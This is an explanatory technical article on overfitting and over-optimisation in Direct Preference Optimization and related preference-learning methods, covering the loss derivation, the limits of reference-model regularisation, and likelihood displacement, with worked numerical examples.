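# Overfitting in Direct Preference Optimisation and Related Methods, and the Regularisation Used Against It

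## What are direct alignment methods, and what should keep the model near its starting point?

Direct alignment methods train a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Before DPO, the standard way to use such judgements was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers trained a separate reward model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring ones. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with an ordinary supervised loss. Several related methods followed, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues gave the family its name in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*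 (2024).

Direct alignment methods are attractive mainly because they save computation. They need no reward model and no compute-intensive sampling from the language model during training, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. But a fixed set of comparisons covers very little of what a language model can do. When preference training begins, the model can already write fluent and mostly sensible answers, which the comparisons alone could not have taught it. So it matters a good deal whether something in the training keeps the model close to its starting point.

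### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A developer normally first trains a pretrained model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of example answers. The developer then uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose").

The model being trained is the policy, $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. That probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens (words or word fragments) in the answer, so it is tiny for any answer of normal length. Researchers therefore work with its logarithm, and a log-probability of −40 is normal for an answer of a few dozen tokens. They measure how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference is usually the SFT model,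 and Rafailov and colleagues note that its fine-tuning has usually included the preferred answers.

To get from choices to a loss function, one needs a model of how people choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer, then

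$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward lead of 1 raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change any prediction, and the DPO derivation depends on this.

This is a strong assumption. Suppose annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry the log-odds add, so they must choose A over C 88% of the time. If they actually do so 73% of the time, no assignment of rewards reproduces their choices, even though the ranking A, B, C is consistent. Cyclic preferences, where C beats A, fit even less well. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a score-based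 method such as DPO can represent the choices exactly only if the log-odds of preference sum to zero around every triangle of answers, apart from cases of probability zero. When this condition fails, a larger network does not remove the error, because no set of scores can reproduce the preferences.

### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

RLHF in its usual form maximises reward minus a penalty for distance from the reference:

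$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises distance from the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

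This problem has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and move the penalty inside the average, so that the policy maximises the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define

$$v(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} v(y'), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{v(y)}{Z(x)}$$

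where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With this definition, the expression under minimisation equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the whole rescaled. With a large $\beta$ the multipliers stay close to one. With a small $\beta$ even modest differences in reward shift the probabilities a lot.

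The formula is useless for direct computation, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ different answers of 100 tokens. The trick in *Direct Preference Optimization* is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

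The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

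What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off two language models. The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and fits it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. Write $h$ for the margin, the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim D}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h)\big]$$

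An answer's implicit reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the reward that the policy behaves as if it had learned. DPO uses the same loss that RLHF developers use to train a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score.

The loss no longer has a separate KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model, which is true but doesn't specify how strong it is. The constraint is meant to work as follows when a dataset is large enough to reveal true choice frequencies. Wills and colleagues show that an unrestricted predictor minimises this kind of loss when it equals the log-odds of the preference. If annotators choose $y_w$ 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1, so training should settle near $\beta h = 1$. That means $h$ is about 2 for $\beta = 0.5$, 10 for $\beta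 = 0.1$ and 100 for $\beta = 0.01$. A larger $\beta$ therefore lets the policy express the same preference while staying closer to the reference. Real datasets often have only one label per pair, which doesn't reveal how often annotators prefer each response, so the constraint can fail.

The result can be "optimal" and still be far from the reference. Any policy that gives only answers the reference can produce is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective for its own implicit reward, because putting that reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ gives $Z(x) = 1$ and returns the same policy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), makes the related point that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution and not during training. The derivation therefore guarantees a sensible distance from the reference only if the implicit reward is right, which depends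 on the data.

### A worked example and the general loss

Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a single preference pair. At the start the policy is a copy of the reference, so both log-ratios are zero, $h = 0$, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose that training then raises the preferred answer's log-probability from −40 to −38 and lowers the rejected answer's from −42 to −50. The log-ratios are $+2$ and $-8$, the implicit rewards are $+0.2$ and $-0.8$, and

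$$h = 2 - (-8) = 10, \qquad \beta h = 1, \qquad -\log \sigma(1) = 0.313$$

The policy now assigns a 73% chance to the annotator's choice. Most of the margin came from the rejected answer, whose probability has fallen by a factor of about 3,000 ($e^{8}$).

The loss depends only on the size of the margin, not on how the policy reached it. If the preferred answer's log-probability had dropped from −40 to −45 and the rejected one's from −42 to −57, $h$ would again be 10 and the loss again 0.313, although both answers had become less likely. Wills and colleagues state that a positive margin means only that the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one, compared with the reference. The preferred answer may still be the less probable of the two. If the reference gives them log-probabilities of −50 and −42 and the trained policy gives −49 and −48, the margin is 7, but the rejected answer is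 still $e$ times as probable as the preferred one under the policy.

DPO's logistic function is one choice among many. Tang and colleagues write the whole family as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim D}\big[g(\beta h)\big]$$

with $g$ a convex function that slopes downward at zero, so that training begins by widening the margin. They arrive at this form by treating preference learning as binary classification, in which the two answers are the input and the annotator's choice is the label. DPO uses the logistic loss, $g(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the squared loss, $g(z) = (z-1)^2$, and reaches it by a separate derivation. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss familiar from support vector machines, $g(z) = \max(0, 1-z)$, and in its original version adds a supervised term on top. Other textbook classification losses fit the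 same slot, and Tang and colleagues list some, such as the exponential loss, that had no counterpart among alignment methods in early 2024. (Raheja and Pochhi call this general form ΨPO. The name properly belongs to a different objective, which *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) sets out and in which the function Ψ acts on the probability of preference.)

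With $\beta = 0.1$ the three losses behave as follows on a single pair:

| Margin $h$ | $\beta h$ | DPO (logistic) | IPO (squared) | SLiC (hinge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 16 | 0 |

All three losses fall between $h = 0$ and $h = 10$. Past that point, the DPO loss keeps falling, the hinge loss stays flat, and the squared loss rises, which pulls the margin back. None of them contains a term for the probability of either answer on its own. *Preference as Reward* criticises both DPO and IPO on this point, because they keep the ratio between the two answers' probabilities near the reference model's ratio but leave each probability free to move.

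### Where the penalty looks

Tang and colleagues prove that the equivalence behind DPO holds for the whole family. The policy that globally minimises the loss is the optimal KL-penalised policy for whichever reward function minimises the corresponding reward-modelling loss. They also warn that the regularisation these losses supply generally differs from the KL penalty in the original objective, because it is averaged over the dataset's answers rather than the policy's own.

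The penalty in the RLHF objective is the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over the reference model's answers. Reverse KL is large when the policy starts giving answers that the reference would hardly ever give, while forward KL is large when the policy stops giving answers that the reference gave often. For example, a reference model might give three possible answers to a prompt probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. A policy that nearly abandons the second answer, moving to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, has a reverse KL of 0.62 and a forward KL of 1.57. A policy that shifts towards the third answer, moving to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, has a reverse KL of 1.61 and a forward KL of 0.64.

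Reverse KL is the natural measure for keeping a model from drifting towards text that the reference model would rarely produce, but estimating it directly requires samples from the current policy. RLHF generates these samples during training. At each step, the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for that answer from the score. If the policy starts to favour such text, it appears among the samples and incurs a large penalty.

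DPO generates no answers during training, and the policy affects the loss only through the probabilities it gives to answers in the dataset. Consider a prompt with a preferred answer, a rejected answer and one further answer outside the dataset, with reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A policy that moves to roughly 0.82, 0.08 and 0.10 makes the preferred answer ten times as likely as the rejected one and leaves the probability of the outside answer unchanged. A policy that moves to 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89 has the same ten-to-one ratio, and therefore the same margin ($h = 2.3$) and the same DPO loss (0.585 at $\beta = 0.1$), but it nearly always gives an answer that no annotator judged. The reverse KL is 0.35 for the first policy and 1.76 for the second, so an RLHF penalty would be larger for the second. Because the DPO loss is the same for both, which of them training produces depends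 on the network, the optimiser and the rest of the data.

Coverage, the degree to which the dataset contains the answers the trained policy might give, is therefore important. By contrast, one can estimate forward KL from existing data. Rafailov and colleagues observe that if SFT has made the reference model's answers resemble the preferred answers, the average log-ratio on preferred answers is approximately the negative of the forward KL. This average is convenient to measure, but it provides little information about what the policy has begun to write instead.

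### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Two problems can arise when training continues for too long, and the literature often conflates them. Overfitting, in the usual statistical sense, means that the policy fits the labels of its particular dataset in ways that do not hold for new prompts, answers or annotators. Over-optimisation is the stage at which more optimisation moves the policy further from the reference while the quality of its answers falls.

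The term "overoptimization" entered this field with Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of GPT-3-era models at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised against the proxies and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later declined. For reinforcement learning they could describe the curve with

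$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before optimisation and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Putting distance from the starting model on the horizontal axis has been the usual way to draw such curves ever since.

One result from Gao and colleagues is a reason not to overrate the explicit KL penalty, which is applied to the model's own samples. When they varied its strength, the gold score at a given distance from the starting model did not measurably improve. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, much as ending the run early would have done. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to their hyperparameters.

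Applying the concept of over-optimisation to DPO takes some care, because DPO has no separate proxy score to compare with the truth. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how over-optimisation would show up there. Rafailov and colleagues answered this a year later by plotting KL against the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge (here GPT-4) prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer. They also describe overfitting as the form over-optimisation takes in supervised learning.

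That definition is defensible, but it obscures a practical difference in how the two problems are detected. Overfitting appears as a gap between performance on the training pairs and on held-out preference pairs, whereas detecting over-optimisation requires generating answers from the policy and judging them. A policy that has memorised mislabelled pairs has overfitted, even if its answers to new prompts are as good as before. A policy can also keep ranking held-out pairs correctly while the answers it generates get worse, because those pairs may not contain anything like its current answers.

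## Why does the reference model stop restraining training on a finite dataset?

The DPO loss can keep a policy near the reference model only when the labels give the margin a finite target, and it acts only through the answers that the labels compare. In a typical preference dataset, this restraint is unreliable for two reasons. When every label on a pair favours the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, without limit. The loss also stays the same when the policy moves probability to answers outside the dataset, as long as the margins don't change. Either problem can occur without the other, and fixing one may not fix the other.

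### How a single label removes the target

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, begin with the case where annotators always prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 100% chance of winning requires an infinite difference in reward. The best policy under the KL penalty then gives B a probability of exactly zero, because no finite $\beta$ makes the penalty large enough to offset that difference.

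Few real preferences are unanimous. The trouble is that a small sample of labels often looks unanimous anyway. If $k$ of $n$ labels favour A and the rest favour B, the pair's average contribution to the DPO loss is

$$-\frac{k}{n}\log\sigma(\beta h) - \Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\log\sigma(-\beta h), \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad \beta h = \log\frac{k}{n-k}$$

where $h$ is the margin of A over B. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) writes the loss with counts of this kind, in which $k$ is a draw from a binomial distribution around the true preference. Suppose the true preference for A is 0.8. The right target is then $\beta h = \log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$, and eight labels out of ten produce exactly that. Nine out of ten produce 2.197, and ten out of ten produce infinity. All ten labels favour A with probability $0.8^{10} = 0.107$. A single label always looks unanimous,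 so its target is always infinite, and one time in five it is infinite in the wrong direction.

The chance that all the labels on a pair agree, in either direction, depends on the number of labels and on the strength of the true preference:

| Labels on the pair | True preference 0.6 | True preference 0.8 | True preference 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.107 | 0.60 |

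Extra labels quickly reduce the share of pairs without a finite target when preferences are nearly even, but help much less when preferences are strong. Even ten labels per pair, far more than most developers pay for, would leave 60% of the pairs in the last column without a finite target.

This is overfitting in the ordinary statistical sense. For the pair with a true preference of 0.8 and one label, which favours A, the training loss at $\beta h = 4.6$ is only 0.01, but the expected loss on a new annotator's label is 0.93. This is worse than the untrained policy's loss of 0.693. The expected loss is lowest, at 0.50, when $\beta h$ is at the correct target of 1.386, and it exceeds the untrained policy's loss when $\beta h$ is above about 3.3.

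Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.996 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.5 to 0.73, although the larger change matters far more to anyone choosing between answers. They also ran a small test with three answers and one label for each pair, in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on a at every value of $\beta$ they tried. By the same logic, DPO drives the probability of an answer that only loses towards zero. They judge this less disruptive than one answer taking all the probability, but far more common, because many answers in a small dataset appear once and lose.

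Other comparisons can keep the margin of a unanimous pair finite. If c had beaten a in the three-answer test, the preferences would have formed a cycle. The three margins around a cycle must sum to zero, so they cannot all grow, and the loss is lowest when each of them is zero. In most preference datasets, an answer appears in only one pair, so no other comparison directly limits that pair's margin. The network may still limit it somewhat, because it has to use the same parameters for similar prompts with opposite labels, but a large network can usually learn to tell such prompts apart.

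### What β still controls

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) argue in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that $\beta$ can limit how fast the optimiser approaches the degenerate solution, but "cannot alter the final destination". Yet Rafailov and colleagues found that the KL of their language models at the end of training clearly depended on $\beta$, and in practice a higher $\beta$ leaves the model nearer the reference.

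The two claims are compatible because no training run reaches the destination. A run ends after a fixed number of steps, with the loss small but above zero. The loss depends on the product $\beta h$, so the margin needed for a given loss is inversely proportional to $\beta$:

| Loss on the pair | $\beta h$ | $h$ at $\beta = 0.01$ | $h$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | $h$ at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
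| 0.1 | 2.25 | 225 | 22.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 460 | 46 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 691 | 69 | 6.9 |

Each further tenfold cut in the loss adds about $2.3/\beta$ to the margin, with no upper limit. So $\beta$ sets how far the policy moves from the reference model for a given reduction in loss, and the learning rate and the number of steps determine how large that reduction is.

Even the remark about speed holds only late in a run. The slope of the loss with respect to $h$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, which equals $-\beta/2$ at the start. Under plain gradient descent, a larger $\beta$ therefore moves the margin faster at first, but the slope then shrinks sooner. In an idealised case where gradient descent acts on the margin itself, a run that reaches $h = 46$ at $\beta = 0.1$ would reach only about 9 at $\beta = 1$ in the same number of steps. Both margins would still be growing. A value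 of $\beta$ that kept one run close to the reference may not do so in a run ten times as long.

A very large margin does not imply a large distance from the reference. Suppose a policy gave one rejected answer zero probability and scaled up the probability of every other answer in proportion. If the reference gave the rejected answer probability $q$, the reverse KL would be $-\log(1-q)$. For $q = 0.5$, as in a toy problem with two answers, that is 0.69. For an answer of a few dozen tokens with a log-probability of −42, it is less than $10^{-18}$. The margin would be infinite in both cases, but in the second, nobody reading the model's output would notice any change. (The forward KL would also be infinite, since the policy would never give an answer that the reference can give.) Unbounded margins therefore seriously harm a language model only if the policy reaches them by moving a lot of probability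 among answers besides the rejected one, which the loss does very little to prevent.

### Answers that the loss leaves free

Fisch and colleagues work out which policies minimise the DPO loss in a simplified setting with $n$ preference pairs and no prompts. Every answer appears in only one pair, and the policy has a separate parameter for each answer, so it can adjust each pair's margin without affecting the others. Each pair's loss approaches zero only as its margin goes to infinity. Every policy that minimises the loss therefore has an infinite margin on every pair, for any $\beta$ above zero (their Proposition 1).

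Their Corollary 1 also assumes that the reference gives every answer a probability strictly between zero and one. A policy then minimises the loss if and only if it gives every rejected answer zero probability and every preferred answer a probability above zero. A real network gives every answer at least a tiny probability, so it can only approach such a policy. The preferred answers' probabilities can be arbitrarily small, and the corollary places no condition on answers outside the dataset.

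In the earlier three-answer example, the reference gave the preferred, rejected and unjudged answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A policy with probabilities of 0.9, 0 and 0.1 and one with 0.001, 0 and 0.999 both bring the loss to zero. Their reverse KLs from the reference are 0.62 and 2.29, but further training on the same pair would not favour either one. Fisch and colleagues describe this as a peculiar kind of overfitting. An overfitted model usually reproduces its training examples too closely, but a policy overfitted in this way might almost never produce anything like the preferred answers in its dataset.

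The assumption of one parameter per answer is false for language models, where changing one token's probability affects every answer that contains the token in a similar context. Fisch and colleagues reply that the setting is more realistic than it looks, because many datasets have one label per pair while the policy has billions of parameters. This is a good defence of Proposition 1, which needs only a network flexible enough to fit every pair. It is a weaker defence of Corollary 1, because what a real network does with unjudged answers depends on the shared parameters that the assumption removes. The corollary shows that the loss permits a policy that gives the preferred answers almost no probability, but not how often training produces one.

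Rafailov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by linear algebra, without requiring unanimous labels or infinite margins. List the log-ratio $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for every possible combination of prompt and answer, and call this enormous vector $\ell$. Each preference pair becomes a row $q_i$ with $+1$ in the position of the preferred answer, $-1$ in that of the rejected answer and 0 everywhere else. The product $q_i^{\top}\ell$ is then the margin of pair $i$, and the general loss given earlier becomes

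$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} g\big(\beta\, q_i^{\top}\ell\big)$$

Stacking the rows gives a matrix $Q$, and the loss depends on the policy only through $Q\ell$. With a dataset of 100,000 pairs, $Q$ has 100,000 rows but a column for every possible answer to every prompt. Because it has so many more columns than rows, $Q$ has a large null space, which contains every direction $u$ with $Qu = 0$. Moving the log-ratios along such a direction changes the policy but leaves every margin unchanged, and so the loss too.

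The log-ratios aren't completely free to move, because the probabilities of all the answers to a prompt must sum to one. If the log-probabilities of both answers in a pair fall by the same amount, the margin between them doesn't change, but some probability is freed. Any answer outside the dataset can take up that probability without changing the loss, because its column in $Q$ contains only zeros. Rafailov and colleagues state a proposition that infinitely many policies minimise the loss while placing probability on answers outside the dataset, provided that some direction in the null space involves only answers from the dataset and every prompt has at least one answer outside it.

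Lowering the log-ratios of all of a prompt's answers in the dataset by the same amount satisfies the condition on the null space for any dataset. The paper describes this condition as the harder one to meet and suggests conflicting labels as a way to meet it, but they aren't needed for that. Conflicting labels are useful because they give the loss a minimum at a finite margin, and the proof needs a minimising policy to start from.

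Their example has three possible answers and two labels, one for $y_1$ over $y_2$ and one for $y_2$ over $y_1$. If the reference gives these two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest when the policy does too. This is true of the policy $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and also of $(0, 0, 1)$, taken as the limit of policies that give $y_1$ and $y_2$ the same shrinking probability. The second policy always gives the third answer, which no annotator has looked at. Both policies have an average loss of 0.693 per label for any $\beta$, but with the reference probabilities used above, the reverse KL is 0.11 for the first and 2.30 for the second.

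This example shows that the two faults are separate. The margin has a finite target, zero, which the policy can reach exactly, yet the loss still doesn't determine whether the policy stays near the reference. Replacing the logistic loss with one that always has a finite target would not help. Azar and colleagues proposed IPO's squared loss to provide such a target, but they show in an appendix that it too has infinitely many minimisers when the data never include one of three answers.

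### A toy tree

To test whether training leads to the bad solutions, Rafailov and colleagues built a problem small enough to track the probability of every sequence. The policy makes three choices in a row, each with three options, so there are 27 possible sequences. The choices stand for tokens and the sequences for answers. The policy was a recurrent neural network, which reuses its parameters from step to step as a language model does. They fine-tuned it on three example sequences, then trained it on a single preference pair made up of two of those examples. They ran this experiment with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

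All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences absent from the preference data, and that probability tended to collect on just a few of them. The pattern was similar at all three values of $\beta$. The IPO and SLiC losses don't reward widening the margin indefinitely, so that incentive can't fully explain the pattern.

The individual runs varied a lot. In one DPO run the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, and three repetitions with the same settings distributed the probability in different ways. Rafailov and colleagues take this variation as a sign that the loss has many solutions. That fits their algebra, but a small network trained on one pair might well be erratic for other reasons. The experiment is good evidence that a network with shared parameters can drift to unjudged answers under all three losses. Because they made the dataset extremely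 small to exaggerate the effect, however, it doesn't show how far a language model trained on 100,000 pairs would drift.

### Does a separate reward model avoid these faults?

RLHF's reward model learns from the same labels with the same logistic loss, so RLHF should have the same problem if the labels cause it. Azar and colleagues explain why the problem may be less severe in RLHF. The rewards that best fit unanimous labels are infinite, but in practice developers regularise the reward model and leave it underfitted, which keeps the rewards finite. The KL penalty can then still restrain the policy to some extent. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

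The reward-modelling loss itself offers no such protection. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows this with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first answer with the second a thousand times and with the third only once. The thousand labels give a good estimate of the reward difference between the first two answers. The single label favours the third answer with probability 0.27, and whichever answer it favours, the fitted difference is infinite. So in 27% of datasets the reward model ranks the third answer infinitely far above the best one, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward will choose it. The paper also proves that more data need not help. For any dataset size above 500 comparisons, there is a three-answer problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted model's loss on fresh comparisons exceeds that of the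 true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. This is because the rare comparison in the problem stays rare as the dataset grows, as also happens when developers enlarge a dataset by adding new pairs with one label each.

Azar and colleagues are therefore right about practice, but the protection they describe comes from incomplete training of the reward model. Zhu and colleagues point to earlier work in which a reward model's loss on held-out data began to rise after one pass through the dataset, which is why developers usually stop there. DPO users can also stop early, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge, and on the compared answers the two methods give the same result if they stop at the same loss. A reward model that stops at a loss of 0.01 on a pair has a reward difference of 4.6, and the best KL-penalised policy for that reward has a margin of $4.6/\beta$. DPO has the same margin when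 it stops at that loss.

Once a developer freezes the reward model, the ideal margin stays finite, at $4.6/\beta$, however long reinforcement learning runs, so at this stage $\beta$ does determine where the policy ends up. In DPO, by contrast, fitting the labels and moving the policy are the same process, so every extra step that fits a label more closely also widens the margin. Fisch and colleagues make a related argument for explicit reward models, whose scores are always finite and so rule out zero probabilities. But a DPO policy also has finite implicit rewards after any finite number of steps, so an explicit reward model's finite scores protect the policy only because the developer stops updating them.

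The effect on answers that appear in no comparison is less clear. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compare DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF. They prove that every policy obtainable by training a reward model and then optimising against it also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be obtained this way. In their example, the reference model gives three answers probabilities of $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, and the only label prefers the first answer to the second. The policy $(0.1, 0, 0.9)$ minimises the DPO loss, but the KL-penalised objective rules it out because the reference never gives the third answer.

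The example depends on the reference giving the third answer zero probability. Language models give every sequence some probability, and with such a reference the example no longer distinguishes the methods. Suppose the reference is $(0.495, 0.495, 0.01)$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If a reward model scores the third answer only 0.61 above the first, and the second far below both, the best KL-penalised policy is $(0.1, 0, 0.9)$ to within rounding. A difference of 0.61 corresponds to a 65% chance that the third answer is preferred to the first, which is a modest error about an answer that no annotator judged. The labels don't rule out this error, just as they don't rule out the same policy under DPO.

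So if RLHF handles unjudged answers better, the advantage must come from how the reward model generalises or how the policy trains. Xu and colleagues provide a little evidence from a synthetic problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers, in which they trained small networks on preference pairs that covered only some of the answers. The reward model gave some uncovered answers high scores, much as DPO's implicit reward did. DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept the probability of such answers low and found the best policy, which Xu and colleagues credit to the explicit KL penalty. This is a single toy problem, and a larger reward error or a smaller $\beta$ could have outweighed the penalty. But it suggests that RLHF's advantage here comes from comparing the policy's own answers with the reference model during training, since its reward model made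 much the same errors on uncovered answers as DPO's implicit reward.

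## Why can preferred answers become less likely during training?

In the earlier worked example, the margin would still be 10 and the loss 0.313 if the preferred answer's log-probability had fallen from −40 to −50 and the rejected one's from −42 to −62. The policy would then be about 22,000 times less likely to give the preferred answer.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls during training even though the loss decreases. Other answers must then gain probability. The paper calls the displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

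The loss permits displacement, and training can produce it because the preferred and rejected answers depend on the same parameters. Gradient descent starts at the reference model and takes small steps, and often a step can't raise the probability of the preferred answer while lowering that of the rejected one.

### How one update moves both answers

The gradient of a log-probability is the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest. Write $g_w$ for the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and $g_l$ for that of the rejected answer. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out the effect of a small step:

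$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

Here $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, and is always positive. The inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how much changing the probability of one answer also changes the probability of the other. The margin changes by $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, so it never shrinks, but the preferred answer becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$.

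Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 5$. The preferred answer's log-probability then changes by $-C$ and the rejected answer's by $-4C$, so both fall while the margin grows by $3C$. If the two lengths are swapped, both answers become more likely, which is a problem if the rejected answer is dangerous. The answers move in the intended directions only if the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths. Yuan and colleagues observe that the rejected answer's gradient is often longer, so both answers usually become less likely.

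The gradients align mainly because the answers share text. When two answers differ by one word in the middle, the contexts before that word are identical, so the upward and downward pushes there cancel. At the differing word, DPO raises the probability of the preferred choice and lowers that of the rejected one. The same words follow in both answers, and DPO pushes each of them up in the preferred context and down in the rejected one. The push is stronger where the model gives the word a lower probability. Yuan and colleagues assume, following earlier work, that this probability is lower after the rejected word, so the downward push is stronger and also lowers the word's probability in the nearly identical preferred context. Each further shared word then lowers the preferred answer's probability a little more.

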